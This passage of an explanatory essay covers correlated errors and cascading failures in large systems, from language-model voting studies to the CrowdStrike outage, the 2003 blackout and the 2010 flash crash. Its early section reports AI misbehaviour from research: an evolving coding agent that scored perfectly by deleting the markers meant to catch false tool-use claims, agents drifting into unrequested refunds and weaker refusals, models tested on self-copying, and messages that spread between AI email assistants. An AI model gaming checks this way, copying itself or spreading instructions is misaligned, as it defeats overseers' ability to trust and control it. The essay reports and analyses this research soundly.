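| New agents that start with the notes of successful ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A message that agents reword and pass on | Yes | Yes | Yes, if some wordings get passed on more often |

Researchers have deliberately built agents that meet all three conditions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe coding agents that rewrite their own programs. The system tests each new version on programming tasks, keeps those that work, and picks from these to produce the next versions, favouring those with high scores. The underlying language model never changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent.

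In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming they had used a tool. The scoring program looked for special markers in the agents' records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the problem of false claims. As in Avida, selection favored the version that passed the test. The researchers could see what happened because they kept a record of every version and its ancestors.

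An agent can also go wrong by learning from its own notes, without any competition between copies. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that noticed refunds led to good ratings and started giving them to customers who had not asked. In another test, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 99% to about 54% after it had built up a memory of earlier tasks. These agents were drifting instead of evolving in Dennett's sense. If their operators had given the notes of the best-rated agents to new ones, the habit of giving unnecessary refunds could have spread through selection.

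Some AI agents already use instructions that can be edited and copied. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, keeps its standing instructions and memory in text files that the agent can edit, and its users share add-on instructions. People mostly decide what gets copied, so these instructions, like farm animals, spread if people find them useful. The risk is that people will copy instructions that seem useful without seeing what else they contain.

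Brittleness offers little protection here, because ordinary language is even more tolerant of changes than macro viruses were. An agent can reword an instruction completely and leave its meaning the same, or change one word and alter how other agents behave. Suppose a million agents pass on their notes a hundred times each, a tenth of the copies contain a change, and one change in 10,000 makes the notes more likely to spread:

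10^6 × 10^2 × 10^-1 × 10^-4 = 1,000

These figures are invented, but they show that agents could produce many successful variants with a population a million times smaller than the trillion machines in the earlier example.

Agents might also spread without anyone choosing to copy them. An agent could install its whole program and model on another computer, or send text that leads other agents to adopt its instructions and pass them on. Copying a large model requires a lot of storage and expensive hardware. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 kinds of task that self-copying would involve, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy. On 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models have become much more capable since then.

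Text can spread between agents more easily than a model can, because the receiving agents already have a model to run it. Researchers have demonstrated this with AI email assistants under controlled conditions. A message that spreads this way resembles the Tierra parasite, which had no copying instructions and used its neighbours'. The message also depends on its neighbours, since it can spread only as long as other agents accept and act on it. Operators can stop it by not letting agents treat incoming messages as instructions, although models do not always keep the two apart. They can also keep a protected master copy of each agent's instructions and restore it regularly. The agent then loses anything useful it has learned since the last restoration, unless somebody reviews the changes and decides which to keep.

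## Why do many components make the same mistake at once?

Components can make the same mistake at the same time if they share a design, receive the same bad input or face a problem that is hard for all of them, even when no fault spreads from one to another. Such errors undermine both cancellation and redundancy, which depend on components making different mistakes.

### A floor under the average

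Suppose N sensors measure the same temperature, and a controller uses their average. Each sensor's error is zero on average and has variance σ². Any two sensors' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Squaring the sum of the errors gives N squares, each σ² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different errors, each ρσ² on average. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

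[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of sensors, N, grows. The second doesn't contain N, so adding sensors can't bring the total below it.

The same formula shows how many independent sensors would give an equally accurate average:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, a hundred sensors are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about three, independent ones. A million sensors are also equivalent to about three, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3.

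| Components | Worth at ρ = 0.001 | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 3.3 |

Weaker correlations between components' errors matter more as a system grows. If a trillion components each make an independent error of about one unit, the total error is typically about a million units. If the errors of any two components have a correlation of one in a million, the total is typically about a billion units. Detecting such a weak correlation by comparing two components would take more than a trillion pairs of observations.

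A shared error need not be systematic. It might raise every sensor's reading today and lower every reading tomorrow. Averaging over many days would then remove the error, but averaging over more sensors would not.

### Three backups that fail together

Engineers who design backups usually care more about how often every backup fails at once than about the average error. Suppose a reactor has three channels that can each shut it down, and each fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times.

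Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a mistake in maintenance. The probability that all three fail is then

0.05 × 10^-3 + (0.95 × 10^-3)³ ≈ 5 × 10^-5

or about once in 20,000 times. That is 50,000 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would make a complete failure five times rarer.

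Engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the symbol for the shared fraction. It is crude because a real common cause may disable only two of three channels. The fraction is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that tests cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Checking that two programs fail together only once in a billion runs takes billions of runs.

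### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Copies of a program share its bugs, so in the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a computer takes the majority result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checked radar reflections against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on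 a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

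About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, one condition depended on whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but it has to accept both 0 and 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these values. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

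Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, repeats an explanation from the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee: some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that programs never fail on 90% of inputs, and that each fails one time in ten on the rest. Each program then fails 1% of the time, so independent programs would fail in pairs once in 10,000 runs. But because all the failures fall on the hard inputs, two programs actually fail together once in 1,000:

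0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Nobody has copied anyone here, and no single event has disabled both programs.

The same reasoning applies to a program and its checker. A flaw is most likely to escape when the checker tends to miss it in the same situations where the author tends to make it. Ghanem expects this to happen when similar AI models write, defend and test the same software, but presents it as a hypothesis because nobody has measured it across all three jobs.

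### The experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of the others, twelve produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

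| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

More than half of the agents' programs passed all of these tests, but failures still coincided nearly four times as often as expected. Many of the failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and for a long, flat triangle the first is much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

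Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting helped a great deal because the other programs could outvote one with an unusual fault. It could not correct for shared faults, and hundreds of failures remained in groups where at least two programs had the same geometry wrong. Redundancy can still be useful when errors are correlated, as long as nobody relies on the system being as reliable as it would be if errors were independent.

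### Do language models give the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

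Components make the same mistake partly because some wrong answers to the questions are more plausible than others. Real problems have plausible wrong answers too, so a model used to check another may still miss its mistakes.

The effect on voting can be severe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth

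9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against a prediction of about 94% for independent voters of the same quality. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

Voting can also be worse than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

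Averages of numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models' rough estimates of various quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. At 0.65, the 15 models are equivalent to only one and a half independent ones.

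The correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out how often all the models fail together. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with zero correlation between the errors of any two. If they behave like three coin tosses, all three are wrong an eighth of the time. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, and the four ways that can happen are equally likely, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

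Models seem to all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them suggest. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% that Chen calculated from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the excess. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems, because none of the answers was right.

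These are mostly test questions, but Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but employers would also have repeated any mistake their models shared about an applicant.

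### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

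Some evidence from programming points the other way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Weaker models tended to make the same generic errors.

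The disagreement may come from what the studies measured. A multiple-choice question offers far fewer ways to be wrong than a program does, and the questions that good models still miss may have an especially plausible wrong answer. So the trend seems real for multiple-choice tests, but it is too early to assume it holds in general.

Even if better models do share more of their mistakes, they don't necessarily make more mistakes together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

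p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both are wrong 7.2% of the time. If two better models are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong only 3.1% of the time. But when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 62% of the time, compared with 36% for the weaker pair, so using it as a checker catches a smaller share of the first model's errors.

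### Traders that read the same news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies how shared behaviour affects a market. Ross and colleagues first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap, because that part pushes the price towards the true value, and compared what was left.

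The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more such models could not reduce this below 0.010, so it would remove at most about half of the variance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 between models, which means that averaging an unlimited number of them would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

More capable pairs of models had more similar remainders, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. This result is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs all came from the same seven models, so they aren't independent. A remainder also isn't necessarily a mistake, since two models may respond to the same price trend in the same sensible way.

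Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were copies of one language model, each given the current and recent prices, its own holdings and an imprecise estimate of the true value. Ross and colleagues ran the market with different proportions of AI traders, using three models in turn.

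Adding AI traders reduced the average gap between price and true value, and adding more reduced it further. The traders tended to make the same trade, but it was usually the right one, so agreement isn't harmful by itself.

In the next experiment, every AI trader received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. Mixed, generic commentary did little damage. In the other version, all eight pieces contained the false claim that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, along with advice to use a lower one. So when the true value rose, the traders sold an asset that was already underpriced. In a market of only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market where everyone traded at random. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with the mixed commentary to between 42% and 68%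 with the false commentary, depending on the model.

The simulation has several limits:

- Ross and colleagues repeated each version of the first market only five times, and each version with commentary only three times.
- They varied the proportion of AI traders but not the total number of traders, so they did not test directly whether the floor persists as a population grows.
- All the AI traders in a given market used the same model, so the simulation cannot show how much a mixture would help.
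- There was only one asset, and no well-informed traders who could profit by betting against the crowd.
- The false commentary was unanimous, never stopped and included instructions. Real misinformation is rarely so consistent.

The experiment is good evidence that a shared false input can turn helpful agents into harmful ones. It is much weaker evidence for the title's claim about better models, which depends mainly on the 21 pairs. Three models are too few to show how ability affects a market.

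### One file, millions of machines

Ordinary software can be more uniform than a group of AI models, so one fault can disable many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

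The file described suspicious behaviour for the software to detect. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, it referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed, and so did Windows. Earlier files had caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike used another program to check new files before release, but that program was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 items, so it approved the file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

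Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. By the company's account, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that its servers use to tell automated visitors from people. The servers' software had room for 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. The whole network received a new version of the file every five minutes. Some versions were good and others bad, depending on which part of the database had produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and they took about three hours to get most traffic flowing and nearly six to restore everything.

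In both cases the faulty file reached each machine directly, so the damage did not depend on one failure causing another. Both companies had many thousands of machines that were working properly until the file arrived. Adding more machines of the same kind would only have increased the number that crashed.

### What diversity can do, and what it costs

Using components with different designs can limit a common failure. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not crash Mac or Linux computers. Cloudflare was running two generations of its traffic-handling software in November 2025, and only the newer one crashed. The older one kept working but treated every visitor as a likely bot, which caused trouble for websites that block bots. On 5 December, another faulty change made the older software fail but not the newer one.

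The second failure shows the drawback of running two designs, which is exposure to the faults of both. Suppose an organization has 1,000 computers with the same security software, which crashes them all once in ten years. If it switches half of them to another, equally reliable product, it loses 500 computers about twice in ten years. The average loss is the same. Diversity is worthwhile if the organization can keep operating with 500 computers but not without any, as a hospital might.

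Writing N versions of a program also costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly used in safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but the benefit is still limited. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%.

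Superficial differences between components don't do much to prevent shared mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to reduce shared faults, and Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions to a model made almost no difference. Using models from different families doesn't seem to help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with probes, which use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

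Choosing models by how they behave may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. The more patterns two models' answers share, the less space they take up when compressed together. Groups of five models chosen for having little in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of equal ability. This is a useful improvement, but the models' errors were still far from independent.

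Designers can also use disagreement as a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This method needs only two programs and a safe way to stop, but it can't catch an error if both programs make the same mistake.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they have made the same error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

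### Releasing changes in stages

Staged release leaves all the components identical but prevents them from changing at the same time. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that later crashed, and waited to see the result, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent files like this one to everybody at once. It introduced staged release for these files after the accident.

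The drawback is delay. CrowdStrike's files protect against new attacks, so a computer that gets its file a day late is unprotected against them for that day. A company can shorten the wait for urgent changes, but it then has less time to notice a fault.

Staging also works only if the fault appears during the trial. A fault that crashes one computer in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial on 1,000 computers. In a full release to ten million, it would crash about a thousand. Faults that take time to develop are even harder to catch. The Patriot's clock error disabled the system only after about 20 hours of continuous running, so a trial that ran each battery for eight hours would have found nothing seriously wrong, however many batteries it included.

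Releasing components in stages does not protect them from a false input that reaches all of them from outside. The traders in the simulated market would have responded to the same false commentary even if their operators had installed them one at a time.

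## How does a local failure spread through a connected system?

In a cascade, a failure passes from one component to the next through whatever connects them, such as power lines, prices or a shared database. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, directly reached each computer it crashed.

### The spread ratio

How far a cascade gets depends mainly on its spread ratio, R. One initial failure directly causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

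1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That comes to two failures at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Small increases matter much more when R is already high. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the average cascade, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty.

If each failure causes more than one further failure on average (R above 1), each round of failures tends to be larger than the last, and the cascade can spread through the whole system. It may still die out early by chance. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events), a cascade that starts with one failure dies out about 82% of the time at R = 1.1 and 20% of the time at R = 2. A few harmless failures are therefore poor evidence that R is below 1.

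Cascades can also vary widely in size when R, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, is below 1. At R = 0.99, about 37% of initial failures cause no others, while roughly one in 60 leads to a total of a thousand or more.

### Thresholds and shifted loads

Many components can keep working when some of their neighbours fail. The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) studied a model in which a component fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is a fifth, a component with five or fewer neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a component with six or more keeps working until at least two have failed.

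If the connections are random, a link leads to a component with k connections with probability kp_k/z, where p_k is the share of components that have k connections and z is the average number of connections. If k is five or less, that component fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Adding up the possibilities gives

R = Σ k(k − 1)p_k / z, for k from 1 to 5

| Average connections per component | R |
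|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Watts found that large cascades are possible in networks with an intermediate number of connections. With very few connections, a failure can't reach much of the network, and with many, one failed neighbour is too small a fraction of a component's neighbours to make it fail too. Near the upper limit of the intermediate range, almost every failure dies out early, but very rarely one that looks no different from the others spreads to nearly the whole network.

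Failures can also spread by shifting load. If ten power lines share a load equally, each at 85% of capacity, and one fails, the other nine rise to 94% and hold. If a second fails, the remaining eight rise to 106% and all of them fail. An estimate of R based on the first failure alone would be zero, because that failure caused no others.

Connections that absorb small shocks can spread large ones. Suppose ten firms each have $10 million in reserve and agree to share any losses equally. If one firm loses $50 million, each pays $5 million and they all survive, whereas without the agreement that firm would have failed. But if the loss is $150 million, each pays $15 million and all ten fail instead of one.

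### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in northern Ohio cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it happened.

At 14:14 the alarm system stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local power company. The operators did not realize this for more than an hour. The regional coordinator should have been able to warn them about overloads, but its software was not working either. An analyst there had turned off the software's automatic schedule while fixing an error and had forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch.

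Three high-voltage lines then touched trees that had grown too tall, and a fourth failed for a different reason:

| Time | Line | Load when it failed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of its emergency limit | Tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of its emergency limit | Tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% of its emergency limit | Tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | Above its emergency limit | Protective relay |

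Each time a line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. After Star–South Canton failed, the power moved to smaller lines. As these failed, the load on Sammis–Star kept rising.

A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which had no short circuit, because the relay could not distinguish a very heavy load from a distant fault. Relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in the same way over the next five minutes. They worked as their designers intended, but each one protected its own line by passing the load to others. Without the relays, the lines might have carried the extra load for another 20 to 30 minutes. One overloaded line did last 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal load. A delay that long might have given operators time to disconnect some customers and keep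 the power on for the rest.

The first three lines failed over 36 minutes, but the final stage, which involved thousands of separate events, took less than three minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

The cascade stopped partly because electrical surges weaken with distance and denser networks to the south and west absorbed them. Broken connections had spread the blackout through Ohio, but they also helped contain it by completely separating the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, so that surges could no longer cross. Within the separated area, most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and automatic equipment cut off some customers to balance supply and demand.

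The Task Force estimated the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Its modelling indicates that cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand (4% to 8% of FirstEnergy's load) around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

A failure can spread through prices, as it can through power lines. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

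US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to an instruction with no price limit. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager used a program that set its selling rate to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

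High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were rapidly passing contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. Suppose, as an invented example, that each contract it sold led to five contracts' worth of trading in that minute. The program would then sell another 0.45 contracts in the next minute, and the effect would fade. If each sale led to twelve contracts' worth of trading, it would sell another 1.08, and the selling would grow. The program had no safeguard against this growth.

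The E-mini's price fell about 3% in four minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares and funds, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that orders to buy the largest of these funds had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level by 2:45 p.m.

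At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some briefly traded for a cent because almost nobody was offering to buy them. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The first cause of the crash is still disputed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. The crash was therefore not purely the result of accidental error, though manipulation alone would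 not explain why the fall spread so far.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Smaller versions of this crash seem to be common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves. According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), they counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and dropped by at least 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and upward spikes, at least a dozen per trading day across the market.

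Johnson and colleagues argued that the market behaves differently at speeds too fast for people to react. In their theory, crashes shorter than 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than 0.95 seconds belong to a phase where machines trade only with other machines. The ten most affected companies were major international banks, which they took as a hint that these brief crashes and spikes were connected with the global financial crisis.

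The price jumps are real, but researchers disagree about their cause. A price can tick down ten times because trading programs set one another off, or because one large order uses up all the nearby offers to buy. Only the first is a cascade. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed most of these crashes on a type of order that US rules allow traders to send to several exchanges at once without waiting for the best price. Brogaard and colleagues (2018) found that high-frequency traders usually dampened extreme moves in single shares but tended to worsen them when several shares moved together. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007–2008 with 2014 and 2021, still describes the mechanisms as controversial.

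The link to the financial crisis is weaker. Bank shares were unusually volatile in those years because the banks were in trouble, which would produce more sudden jumps even if the jumps had no effect on the crisis. Thousands of these events ended without wider damage, so most of them evidently had a low spread ratio.

### Do trading halts work?

A trading halt gives people and programs time to detect a price that makes no sense. After 2010, US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for any stock whose price moves too far too fast. They also revised an older rule, which now stops all stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

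The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, but it is only one case, and nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. The whole US market halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before them. The group's members had designed or used the system they were judging, so their conclusion is not fully independent.

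China had the opposite experience. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day under these rules, trading resumed after the first halt and prices reached the second limit within minutes, apparently because traders rushed to sell for fear of being locked in. The limits were very close together, which probably made the rush worse. Regulators dropped the rules that evening.

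Halts can also break useful connections. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders could not tell what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds fell much further than the assets they held. Halts seem to work best when they cover everything that traders price together and when the price limits that trigger them are far enough apart that people do not rush to get out before trading stops.

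### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the chain of errors.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the program. When 212 orders reached the missed server, Power Peg started up and, unable to detect that the orders were complete, kept sending smaller orders for each of them, which led to four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

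Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault, because further orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, the account would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. It also had no procedure for shutting the system down, and the trading went on until staff managed to stop it.

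Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10%, and other traders gained or lost as a result. But the malfunction did not spread to other firms' systems, and most of the loss fell on Knight. The case is an example of leverage, in which a faulty component that controls enough money can ruin its owner even if the failure hardly spreads.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other organisations. Its outage in October 2025 began with the list of addresses for its database service, DynamoDB. Computers find one another through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updated DynamoDB's entries there automatically. Three copies of the updating program ran independently for reliability.

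AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of a program that updates the service's network addresses interfered with each other. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use. One copy then became unusually slow. While it was working, a second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one. The second copy then deleted that list because it was old. This left DynamoDB's main address entry for northern Virginia empty, and computers there could no longer find the service.

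Engineers restored the entry in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours because other systems had got into trouble:

1. AWS also rents out virtual servers. The program that manages the physical machines underneath them needs DynamoDB to keep confirming which machines are available, and during the outage these confirmations expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that they expired again before it could finish, which created still more work. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.
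2. New servers could then start, but the program that connects them to the network had a large backlog. It took another five hours to return to normal.
3. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, tested new servers before their connections were ready. The tests failed, then passed, then failed again, so the load balancers kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This overloaded the testing system, and more capacity went out of service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

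Most of the delay came from the recovery. Hours of postponed work arriving at once overwhelmed programs that would have handled ordinary demand. To fix the problem at each stage, people had to decide to slow something down or turn off an automatic response.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. Keeping regions separate therefore contained most of the damage, although some customers elsewhere could not sign in because signing in depended on the Virginia region.

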